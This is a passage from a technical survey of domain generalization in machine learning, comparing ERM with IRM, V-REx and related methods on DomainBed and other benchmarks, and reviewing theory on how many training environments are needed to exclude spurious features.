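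| Colour disagrees with label in test environment | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 20% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

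ERM's 52.0% is higher than the 17.1% from the original experiment because it averages three tests, and only the third repeats that experiment. In the first two, the training data include the environment with reversed colours. Colour then disagrees with the label in about half of the pooled images, which makes it almost useless, so ERM learns shape and comes close to the maximum of 75%. In the third test, ERM scored 10.0%, exactly what the colour rule would get, and all eight alternatives scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. V-REx's average of 52.1% suggests that it also relied on colour in that test, although it had reached 68.7% with settings chosen on test data.

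Training-environment validation selects a colour-based network if any of the 20 settings produces one, because such a network is right about 85% of the time on the validation images and a shape-based network at most 75%. This in effect uses ERM to choose the settings, and it fails for the same reason as using ERM to fit the weights. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation, and suggests that DomainBed may report lower scores for many methods because model selection relied on a spurious correlation in the validation data.

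Leave-one-out cross-validation fails differently. When the 10% environment is the test, the training environments have 20% and 90% disagreement. Each trial network trains on only one of them and learns to use colour. A network trained at 20% is right on only 10% of the images in the other environment, while one trained at 90% learns the reversed rule and is right on 20%. A network that had learned nothing would score 50%, so cross-validation favours settings under which networks barely learn. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 46.0% in this test, and why five of the eight alternatives scored within one point of 50%.

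With only two training environments, this rule also cannot help choose β for V-REx, because each trial network has a single training risk, and the variance of one number is zero whatever β is.

Under oracle selection, IRM is almost 12 points ahead of ERM on Colored MNIST, and the whole lead comes from the environment with reversed colours. The 20 settings that the search drew for IRM therefore included good ones, but neither of the other selection rules picked them.

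Poor selection does not seem to explain the ties on the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, at least for IRM. With oracle selection, IRM averages 69.0% across those six and ERM averages 70.7%. On Terra Incognita, ERM gained 5.5 points from oracle selection, whereas the best alternative was only 2.1 points above ERM when both used training-environment validation.

### Accuracy at home and accuracy elsewhere

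Training-environment validation works well if the models that are most accurate on data from the training source are also the most accurate on data from other sources. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how often this is true in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on new examples from its training source and on examples from a different source.

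They then rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected set with the same classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new set (R² = 0.997). For satellite images from later years the figure was 98.4%, even though the test measured accuracy in the worst region. Changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

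Models on such a line can still lose a lot of accuracy in a new environment. The line only means that the drop is predictable from in-distribution accuracy, and that the way to improve accuracy in the new environment is to improve in-distribution accuracy. A penalty that lowers in-distribution accuracy would then be expected to lower accuracy in the new environment too.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a Gaussian centred on y·μ, with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. In the new environment the centre moves to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation becomes γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. (This β has nothing to do with the V-REx penalty.) A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 has

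home accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

accuracy elsewhere = Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ)).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. With d = 100,000, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the second term nearly disappears, leaving a line through the origin with slope α/γ on the probit scale. At a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy in its original environment has about 82% in the new one, and a classifier with 99% has about 95%.

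The argument requires Δ to be independent of the classifier, which fails when there is a spurious feature. Training gives θ a large component along the spurious feature, and the shift moves the data along that same feature. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but far less accurate when the colours reverse. A line through the two rules therefore slopes steeply downwards, and among models on that line, choosing the one with the highest accuracy in the training environments selects the one that does worst after the shift.

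Miller and colleagues also found exceptions in their own data. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals, networks with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50% and 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong augmentation reduced it. For camera traps, R² was 0.881 among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

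Another exception was CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, where R² was 0.44. This may be because the noise changed the shape of the data's covariance, and the Gaussian model predicts a line only if that shape stays the same. When Miller and colleagues instead added noise with the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data can even turn the relation negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error in the new environment when the data has wrong labels and many nuisance features (inputs that carry no information about the label). A plausible mechanism is that the model uses nuisance features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm until a new environment changes those features. They add that a simple spurious feature can have a similar effect, because it overshadows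 the more complex features that determine the label.

### Whether the benchmarks can test for spurious features

The straight lines are encouraging for anyone whose data resemble these datasets, but they raise doubts about whether the datasets test robustness. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark cannot measure robustness to spurious features if home accuracy and accuracy elsewhere rise together. If relying on a spurious feature reduced accuracy in the test environment, models that relied on it more would do better at home and worse elsewhere. On their account, ERM often performs best because the popular benchmarks lack such shifts.

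Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that Colored MNIST is probably the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment affects which label is correct. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a benchmark with deliberately planted spurious correlations, observes that the other DomainBed datasets were not built around such correlations. A sketch of a dog lacks the colours and textures of a photograph, which makes it harder to recognise, but it need not contain any feature that suggests the label "horse".

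Six of DomainBed's seven datasets mainly test covariate shift, whereas penalties such as those of IRM and V-REx mainly address cues whose relation to the label changes. Colored MNIST contains such a cue, but the selection rule prevented the penalties from having any effect there.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations of varying strength to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Alternatives to ERM had a significant advantage only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than guessing. This supports the explanation that ERM's strength on benchmarks depends on mild shifts. Even in the extreme cases, however, the alternatives did poorly compared with a model trained on data without the added correlation.

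*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds through theoretical analysis that methods based on groups or environments do best when the spurious signal has few dimensions and changes strongly, as colour does in Colored MNIST and the background does in Waterbirds. Shifts like those in the rest of DomainBed are subtle and spread over many dimensions, which makes conditions less favourable for these methods. In the paper's experiments, the gaps between methods also shrank with more data. On a version of Colored MNIST where ERM did not collapse, ERM was 13 points below a network trained on grey images and 3 points below IRM when there were 500 training examples. With 2,000 examples, those gaps were 3 points and 1 point.

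Average accuracy can hide the effect of a spurious feature on part of the test data. Suppose one model is more accurate than another in the training environments. In a new environment, it scores 15 points higher on half of the test images and 5 points lower on the other half. Its average is still 5 points higher, which hides the loss. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such losses by selecting test examples with a gradient-based method. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which higher accuracy in the training environments went with lower accuracy in the new one.

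A search like this will always find some examples by chance, because thousands of images will include a few that better models happen to get wrong. Chance is a less convincing explanation for half a test set, or for images that share recognisable content, as these subsets do. The result also weakens the simplest version of the earlier criticism, since some of these benchmarks may contain harmful correlations that the reported figure doesn't show.

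DomainBed's ties between ERM and other methods apply directly if the expected shift is a change of style or camera, but six of the seven datasets give little information about shifts in which a particular cue's relationship to the label reverses. The datasets are not a representative sample of real deployments, so we can't use them to estimate how common such reversals are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their tasks were realistic, remarking that a person who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few.

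### Pretraining and augmentation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM beat earlier published results because of a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. They did not test these factors separately. The factors also do not explain why the eight alternatives, which had the same network, augmentation and tuning, did not clearly beat ERM.

One possible explanation is that good pretrained features leave the penalties little to correct. A network that has learned to recognise animals against ImageNet's many backgrounds may depend less on the scenery at four camera sites. This can't be the whole explanation, because Koh and colleagues trained their Camelyon17 networks from scratch and the alternatives to ERM still did no better.

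Augmentation can stop a network from relying on a feature more directly than a penalty can. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, since a network that sees the same object in many random colours cannot use colour to identify it. On Colored MNIST, training on grey images gave 73% accuracy, more than IRM or V-REx reached. But someone has to know which feature to remove. For photographs and drawings, random colours and crops are a reasonable guess, and they cover many of the differences between environments.

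Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that standard evaluations do not show which factors cause a method to perform poorly, and they propose splitting its error into components. This would help here because a network that never learned the stable feature can have the same accuracy as one that learned it but gave it too little weight.

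*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence about the training recipe. The researchers kept the average loss as the objective but trained for longer, averaged the network's weights over the course of training, started from better pretrained weights, and retrained on the validation data after choosing the training length. On the five DomainBed datasets not based on MNIST, these changes raised a ResNet-50's score from 64.2% with ordinary ERM to 68.9%. Weight averaging mattered most, and without it the score was 65.9%.

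Other researchers had already reported gains over ERM on these datasets, and Teterwak and colleagues list several of them, all with a ResNet-50:

| Method | What it adds to ERM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 64.2% |
| CORAL | matching features across environments | 64.5% |
| MIRO | staying close to the pretrained features | 65.9% |
| SWAD | averaging weights during training | 66.9% |
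| SWAD and CORAL | both of the above | 67.3% |
| DiWA | averaging many separately trained networks | 68.0% |
| MIRO and SWAD | both of the above | 68.1% |
| ERM++ | a better training recipe | 68.9% |
| ERM++ and MIRO | both of the above | 69.4% |

SWAD, MIRO and DiWA now beat DomainBed's ERM by more than a point. They do so by limiting how far fine-tuning moves a network from what it learned in pretraining, or by averaging out chance effects of a single training run, rather than by comparing environments. Matching features across environments adds 0.3 points to ERM and 0.4 to SWAD.

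ERM++'s lead over the older methods comes partly from starting with pretrained weights that the others did not use. With the standard weights, it scores 67.6%, slightly below DiWA and the combination of MIRO and SWAD. It needs far less computation than DiWA, which trains dozens of networks.

### Features from CLIP and DINOv2

The choice of pretraining mattered much more when a vision transformer, a newer type of network, replaced the ResNet-50. Teterwak and colleagues applied their recipe to transformers of the same basic size and varied the pretraining. Average accuracy was 65.3% after pretraining on ImageNet and 67.5% after pretraining on a larger version of it. It rose to 76.9% with CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, and to 78.6% with DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images. No penalty in DomainBed raised average accuracy by nearly that much.

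Good pretrained features did not help when fine-tuning was careless. A transformer trained with ordinary ERM scored only 61.1% overall, less than the much older ResNet-50, and 35.3% on Terra Incognita. Teterwak and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting and to forgetting of the pretrained features. They gained a further 1.6 points by training only the transformer's attention layers.

Higher pretraining accuracy does not reliably indicate which weights to start from. One of the ResNet-50 versions compared had 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 4.3 points above the standard weights, but averaged 4.3 points below them in the held-out environments. This does not contradict Miller and colleagues, who measured home accuracy on the task itself after fine-tuning.

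When a network is pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, those images probably include sketches, cartoons and clip art, in which case the held-out environment is not really new. Teterwak and colleagues checked this with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that they used as a stand-in for such pretraining data. For each of 200 images from each dataset, they retrieved the closest match in LAION-400M and checked by eye whether it was a duplicate. They also added two datasets that do not come from the web, FMoW (satellite images) and PCAM (tissue slides from Camelyon).

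| Dataset | Duplicates found | CLIP without fine-tuning | ERM++ from CLIP | ERM++ from DINOv2 | ERM++ from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Office-Home | 8% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 50.8% |
| VLCS | 0% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 0% | 23.1% | 59.5% | 67.4% | 52.9% |
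| FMoW | 0% | 19.7% | 48.2% | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| PCAM | 0% | 55.3% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 89.4% |

On PACS, CLIP matches images to class names so well that training on three of the four styles adds only 0.1 points. With CLIP, PACS is therefore no longer much of a test of how to learn from several environments. The duplicates are too few to explain such scores directly, but they suggest that the pretraining data cover these styles closely.

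On satellite images, a more demanding case, starting from CLIP was no better than starting from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, though DINOv2 was almost 7 points better. On the tissue slides, all three starting points gave accuracies of about 90% or more, compared with 70.3% for Koh and colleagues' ERM networks at their test hospital. The comparison is rough because Koh and colleagues trained from scratch and deliberately tested on the most distinctive of the five hospitals.

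None of these experiments shows how pretrained features perform when a useful cue's correlation with the label reverses. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. ERM++'s scores do not show whether this assumption holds, because they come from the kind of benchmark he objects to.

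### A comparison with video, sound and text

The most recent large comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to test ERM and eight specialised methods on six datasets. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten random combinations of settings, chose among them by training-environment validation, and averaged the result over three random seeds.

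The three tasks were recognising actions from video, sound and motion; diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound; and judging sentiment from video, sound and text. The video networks were pretrained on a large collection of human actions, and the motor network was a small one with four layers.

Dong and colleagues conclude that under fair conditions the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. Their own figures are kinder to the methods than that. The table compares ERM with MOOSA, a method that trains the network on additional puzzles, such as predicting one kind of input from another:

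| Task and inputs | ERM | MOOSA | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video and sound | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% |
| Kitchen actions, all three inputs | 63.0% | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, all three inputs | 67.9% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

In the multi-source tests, which train networks on several environments, MOOSA has a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input. Its lead ranges from 1.0 to 8.3 points, with a mean of 3.5. In the first version of DomainBed, the largest lead over ERM on any single dataset was 2.1 points under the same selection rule. The claim of marginal improvements fits the sentiment task and several of the other methods. The method that was best on kitchen actions with video and sound came last on motor faults, below ERM.

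MOOSA's additional puzzles concern the relation between video, sound and motion within one example, so its gains are not evidence for penalties on differences between environments. JAT, the method in this comparison that most directly trains for features that do not reveal the environment, was ahead of ERM by 3.2 points on kitchen actions with video and sound, 1.0 on motor faults and 0.5 on sentiment.

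All of the methods remain far below the accuracy achievable on this data. A network trained on data from the test environment diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly. In the hardest of the four operating conditions, ERM reached 42.3% and MOOSA 51.1%.

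## How many environments are needed to rule out a spurious feature

DomainBed trains each network on between two and five environments. With so few, a predictor can depend on spurious features and still have the same risk in every training environment, because a change in one feature can cancel a change in another. The number needed depends on how the environments differ and on whether the predictor has to work in new environments on average, in nearly all of them, or in the worst one.

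### Two effects that cancel

Suppose that Y has one cause and two effects:

X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance 1  
Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance 1  
X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance s₂  
X3 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance s₃

In the first training environment s₂ = 0.5 and s₃ = 1.5, and in the second the two values trade places. For the predictor aX1 + bX2 + cX3, the risk under squared error is

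(1 − a − b − c)² + (1 − b − c)² + s₂b² + s₃c².

With equal amounts of data from the two environments, s₂ and s₃ both average 1, and ERM gives each input a coefficient of 1/3. The risk is then 1/9 + (s₂ + s₃)/9. Since s₂ + s₃ = 2 in both environments, the risk is 1/3 in both.

The variance of the risks is therefore zero, and V-REx returns the ERM solution for every β. The IRMv1 penalty is also zero, because the mean of the squared prediction and the mean of the prediction times Y are both 5/3 in each environment. The two noise terms enter the prediction only through their sum, which has variance 2 in both environments. The prediction and Y therefore have the same joint distribution in both, so no other penalty on the predictions would help. The predictor also satisfies the constraint in the exact form of IRM, with the average of the three inputs as its only feature.

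If both noise variances later rise to 10, the risk becomes 21/9, or about 2.33. The causal predictor, which uses X1 alone, has a risk of 1 throughout.

The training data do contain a warning, which appears when we fit each environment separately:

| Data | Coefficient of X1 | Coefficient of X2 | Coefficient of X3 | Risk on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
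| Environment 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Both pooled | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Invariant causal prediction, which tests subsets of the original inputs, would reject every subset that contains X2 or X3. It would accept both the subset containing only X1 and the empty subset, which passes because the variance of Y is 2 in both environments. The method would therefore select no inputs, which is safe but leaves the analyst without a predictor.

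Adding a third environment where s₂ and s₃ are both 1.5 rules out both effects, because equal risks across all three environments require b = 0 and c = 0. A third environment with both variances at 1 would add nothing, since their sum is again 2. Two environments would have been enough if they had been (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5), because using either effect would have raised the risk in the second. The number of environments therefore matters less than whether they differ in enough directions.

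### One more environment than there are spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features follow Gaussian distributions centred on y times a mean. The stable features have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the k spurious features have a mean μ_e and variance σ_e² that depend on the environment e. The learner sees a one-to-one function of all these features and has unlimited data from each of m training environments.

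Suppose first that this function and the learner's representation are both linear. If m is greater than k, then, apart from degenerate cases, every representation that meets IRM's condition and has a useful classifier excludes the spurious features. If m is at most k and the means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also meets the condition and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM ranks it above that predictor.

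The threshold comes from counting equations. Take a direction p in the space of spurious features and combine them into the single number p·z. The best classifier weights this number by 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e², for p of length 1, so the same weight is best everywhere if

p·μ_e = c·σ_e² for every training environment e,

where c is any constant. That is m linear equations in k + 1 unknowns, the k components of p and the constant c. A nonzero solution always exists when m ≤ k. With one more environment, the equations usually leave only zero.

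Suppose the two spurious features have means (1.5, 0.5) in one environment and (0.5, 1.5) in the other, with all variances equal to 1. Their sum has mean 2 and variance 2 in both environments. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses only a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Combining the sum with the stable feature gives 96%, and IRM and ERM both select this combined classifier. In a new environment where the spurious means are (−1, −1), the combined classifier is right 28% of the time, while the stable feature alone still gives 84%.

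Rosenfeld and colleagues compare their threshold with the condition that Arjovsky and colleagues gave for IRM. With 10 stable and 100 spurious features, Arjovsky's condition requires more than 110 environments and Rosenfeld's requires more than 100. The training images in Camelyon17, a tumour dataset, come from three hospitals, which is far too few to meet either condition unless very few features vary between hospitals.

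Yet in the simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM recovered the causes well from three environments, even with ten effects. In half of those setups, the noise in all ten effects rose and fell together, as in the pair (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5) above. The negative half of the theorem does not apply there because it requires linearly independent means. The number of spurious features therefore tends to overestimate the number of environments needed when one change, such as a new scanner, shifts many features at once.

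A different algorithm may also need fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a variant of the same model in which ERM and IRM both fail unless the number of environments grows at least in proportion to the number of spurious features. Its algorithm repeatedly matches the distributions of features across environments, and with high probability the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. Going from 1,000 spurious features to 1,000,000 would double the number of environments needed. The guarantee is for the paper's Gaussian-style model, and feature matching with CORAL gave no comparable advantage on DomainBed's images.

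Even with enough environments to rule out spurious features, doing so may take an impractical amount of computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard, even when all relations are linear, though this result concerns the hardest instances. The paper also offers a method that is efficient under additional conditions and whose solution moves smoothly from the most predictive one to the causal one as the penalty grows.

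### Why more environments may not help IRMv1

The environment count above applies to a Gaussian model. Without that assumption, IRMv1 can fail to rule out a spurious feature no matter how many environments there are. Kamath and colleagues showed this on their two-input version of Colored MNIST, in the case where IRMv1 depends on colour more than ERM does.

Adding environments does not fix this. For any fixed predictor, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is a linear function of the rate at which colour and label mismatch. A linear function that is zero at the two training rates, 20% and 25%, is zero at every rate, so the predictor passes IRMv1's test in all environments of this family, including the one with reversed colours. The penalty would still be zero if one trained on the reversed environment itself, although relying on colour would then raise the average loss.

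Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the weakness to the form of the constraint. With squared error, IRMv1 requires the mean of prediction times label to equal the mean squared prediction in each environment. Both quantities can change between environments, so the constraint keeps neither of them fixed. In their smallest example, with one stable feature, one spurious feature and two environments, each constraint is an ellipse in the plane of the two weights. The ellipses cross at four points: the invariant predictor, the predictor that always outputs zero, and two predictors that use the spurious feature. One of those two has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

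They propose instead requiring the mean of prediction times label to be the same in every environment. For a linear predictor, this constraint is linear in the weights, so training has a single optimum. They prove that the constraint removes all k spurious features if there are more than k environments and the average product of each spurious feature with the label varies across them in enough directions. In the example with two cancelling effects, this average does not vary, because the average of X2·Y is 2 whatever the noise in X2. ERM's predictor would therefore satisfy the new constraint in any number of environments that differ only in this noise, whereas V-REx needs just one well-chosen additional environment, although it misses other kinds of change.

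### Predictors that look invariant in training

With a nonlinear representation, we can no longer find the number of environments needed by counting dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of training examples in the space of spurious features. They then construct a predictor that uses only the stable features for examples inside the balls and all the features for examples elsewhere. It therefore behaves invariantly on almost all the training data and like ERM almost everywhere else.

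In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian examples lie at about the same distance from their centre, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains nearly all of them. With 100 spurious features of variance 1 and a ball radius of about 14, the share outside is at most exp(−12.5), or about four in a million. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this share. Someone with 100,000 training images would probably have none outside the balls and could not tell this predictor from a truly invariant one.

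Suppose there are three training environments, and the centre of a new one is at least about 34 away from all the training centres and their mirror images. By the theorem, the predictor then agrees with ERM on at least 97% of the new examples. If the spurious features also point strongly enough in the opposite direction in the new environment, the predictor is wrong on almost all of its examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and other penalties. They conclude that a nonlinear learner needs training environments that cover the range of possible ones, and that one could then expect ERM to do as well.

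The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it, which would require the network to learn a sharp boundary around the training clusters. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction needs environments that hardly overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. The environments in Colored MNIST do overlap, since they all contain red and green images of the same digits, and IRM learned shape there with suitable settings. Hospitals with different scanners are closer to the case in the theorem.

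### When IRM needs more data than ERM

All the results so far assume unlimited data from each environment. Ahuja and colleagues compared how many samples ERM and IRM need when the class of candidate representations is finite and IRM allows a penalty of up to a small number ε.

Under covariate shift, both methods converge to the same predictor, so IRM can offer at most a difference in speed. If losses lie between 0 and 1, ERM comes within ν of the lowest risk, with probability 1 − δ, after

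(8/ν²)·ln(2K/δ) samples,

where K is the number of candidates. With K = 1,000, ν = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 34,000. With a loss gradient of at most 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound for IRM is about 36,000. A tighter penalty of ε = 0.01 raises it to about 590,000. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that IRM would be slower in practice, but they give no reason to prefer it.

When the input includes effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to the wrong predictor, and more samples do not help. For linear and polynomial models, IRM gets within a distance proportional to √ε of the invariant predictor with a number of samples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes up to 16 times as many samples. IRM also needs on the order of n^p environments, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. For ten inputs, that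 means roughly ten environments for a linear relation, 100 for a quadratic one and 1,000 for a cubic one.

The experiments show the same division. Neither method was clearly better on a version of Colored MNIST where colour and label are linked only through the selection of images, which is a case of covariate shift. On three versions with hidden causes, effects of the label, or both, IRM did much better than ERM, which performed poorly at every sample size. The theory requires the label to be equally noisy around its expected value in every environment, so it does not cover the linear model where σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another.

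### A repeated game in which ERM is optimal

The results above count against IRM but don't give a positive reason for ERM. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) gives one for a different problem, in which the learner encounters many environments in turn and can improve after each.

The game starts with a fixed set of environments, a convex set of possible parameters and a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Each round then has three steps:

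1. The player chooses parameters.
2. The adversary chooses a mixture of the environments, using non-negative weights that sum to 1.
3. The player suffers the risk of the chosen parameters on that mixture and learns how every other choice would have done.

After T rounds, the player's regret is the total risk suffered minus the total risk of the best fixed parameters for the whole sequence. An obvious strategy in each round is to play the parameters with the lowest total risk over all previous rounds. This is ERM with each past environment weighted equally. This strategy's regret grows in proportion to log T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

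Researchers in online learning already knew this. The new result is that no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor, even if the player knows all the environments in advance, as long as the adversary can always find a mixture on which the player's current choice could be improved. After t environments, one more adds regret of order 1/t under the best possible strategy, and ERM achieves this rate.

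For example, suppose that all labels are −1 in one environment and +1 in the other, the player predicts a single number, and the adversary alternates between the environments. ERM predicts the average of the labels so far. Over 1,000 rounds, its total squared error is only 9.4 more than that of the best fixed prediction, so it has almost no regret. But the best fixed prediction is 0, which has a squared error of 1 in every round, so ERM is still useless for predicting the label.

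The optimality result depends on the choice of benchmark. The benchmark is the fixed predictor that minimises the sum of the risks over the whole sequence, which is the ERM solution on all T environments. The game measures how fast a learner approaches that solution, and no learner approaches it faster than ERM on the environments seen so far. A learner that plays the invariant predictor from the start may have lower risk in the worst round and still have large regret.

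The result also depends on the learner getting feedback after each round. Suppose a learner has seen the two training environments of Colored MNIST and then meets the reversed one repeatedly, each time choosing between the colour rule and the shape rule by their average error so far. It uses colour in the first reversed round and is wrong 90% of the time. This raises colour's average error to 40%, so the learner switches to shape and is wrong 25% of the time in later rounds. Over many rounds, the first reversed round has little effect on the learner's average error. A company that deploys a model once, without collecting new labels, has no chance to switch and is left with the 90% error. Rosenfeld and colleagues present the game as a supplement to worst-case analysis, which they still consider appropriate for safety-critical uses. They think the game fits gradual shifts better, since the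 environments that occur naturally are rarely the worst possible ones.

They also let the adversary use negative weights, as in MM-REx. This breaks the guarantee, because subtracting one convex risk from another can give a non-convex function. For example, the risks θ² and θ⁴ + θ²/2, with weights 2 and −1, combine to 1.5θ² − θ⁴. If the player chooses a θ between −1 and 1, the adversary uses this combination, which equals −10 at θ = 2. If the player chooses a θ outside this range, the adversary uses θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. No strategy can stop the regret from growing in proportion to T.

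If the adversary must choose the whole sequence in advance, the lowest possible regret is of order √T. A version of ERM that adds random noise to its objective achieves this, but only if it can solve non-convex problems, and achieving any regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard. For 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, so extrapolation increases the computation needed far more than the data needed. The negative results somewhat overstate the difficulty of the real problem, because the adversary in the example uses a score of −10, which no actual environment could produce with squared error.

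### The average new environment

A guarantee for new environments requires an assumption about how they relate to the old ones. The simplest is that both are random draws from one population. Suppose colour disagrees with the label in 15% of images in 95% of environments, and in 90% of images in the remaining 5%. Averaged over environments, the colour rule's error is 18.75% and the shape rule's is 25%. ERM with equally weighted environments will select the colour rule, and training on more environments makes this more certain. That is the right choice for someone who cares about average error, although the colour rule fails in one environment out of 20. ERM would switch to shape only if reversed environments made up more than about 13% of the population.

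Two papers from September 2026 address the average case and ask how much data each environment must supply. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a requirement of the form

N ≥ A/(ε²m) + B/ε,

where N is the number of samples per environment, m the number of environments and ε the target for the average excess loss. A depends on the range of the loss and the required confidence. B grows with the VC dimension and is smaller when the labels are less noisy near the decision boundary. The first term falls as environments are added and the second does not, so even with infinitely many environments each would need a minimum number of samples.

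One step of the proof relies on the false assumption that a single predictor fitted to all environments has an average training loss no higher than that of separate predictors fitted to each. The reverse is true. If all labels are 1 in one environment and 0 in another, separate predictors make no errors and any single predictor has an average error of 50%, yet the claimed bound goes to zero as N grows. The bound does hold if one classifier is optimal in every environment, but Zheng set out to avoid that restriction.

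The simplified formula also drops a positive term. With ε = 0.05, three environments and plausible constants (A = 6 and B = 20), it gives about 1,200 samples per environment, but the original bound falls to 0.05 only at about 2,300.

The companion paper, Zheng's *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), considers ERM with a penalty on the size of the predictor. It bounds the difference between the average risk in the new environments and the training risk, and one part of the bound shrinks as the penalty, the number of environments or the number of samples per environment increases. However, the proof takes an inequality for a predictor fixed in advance and applies it to one chosen with the data, which is not valid without further argument. A predictor that memorises its training labels illustrates the problem.

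The bounds in both papers include a term for the distance between the old and new distributions, and more training data does not reduce it. For losses between 0 and 1, this term in the companion paper is 2√2 times the average Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Once the average distance exceeds about 0.35, the term alone is greater than 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound rules nothing out. Both results are best treated as tentative.

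### Nearly every new environment

Someone responsible for each hospital separately needs more than a good average. In the population where 5% of environments are reversed, the training data must first include a reversed environment. Two random training environments include none 90% of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Once one is included, minimising the largest training risk selects shape, because the colour rule has 90% error in the reversed environment. ERM still selects colour when one of the 59 environments is reversed.

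*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. It assumes only that some predictor in the class has an error of at most τ − α in every environment, where τ is an error rate the user can accept and α is a margin. It assumes nothing else about how the environments are related. The goal is to find a predictor whose error exceeds τ in at most a small share γ of new environments.

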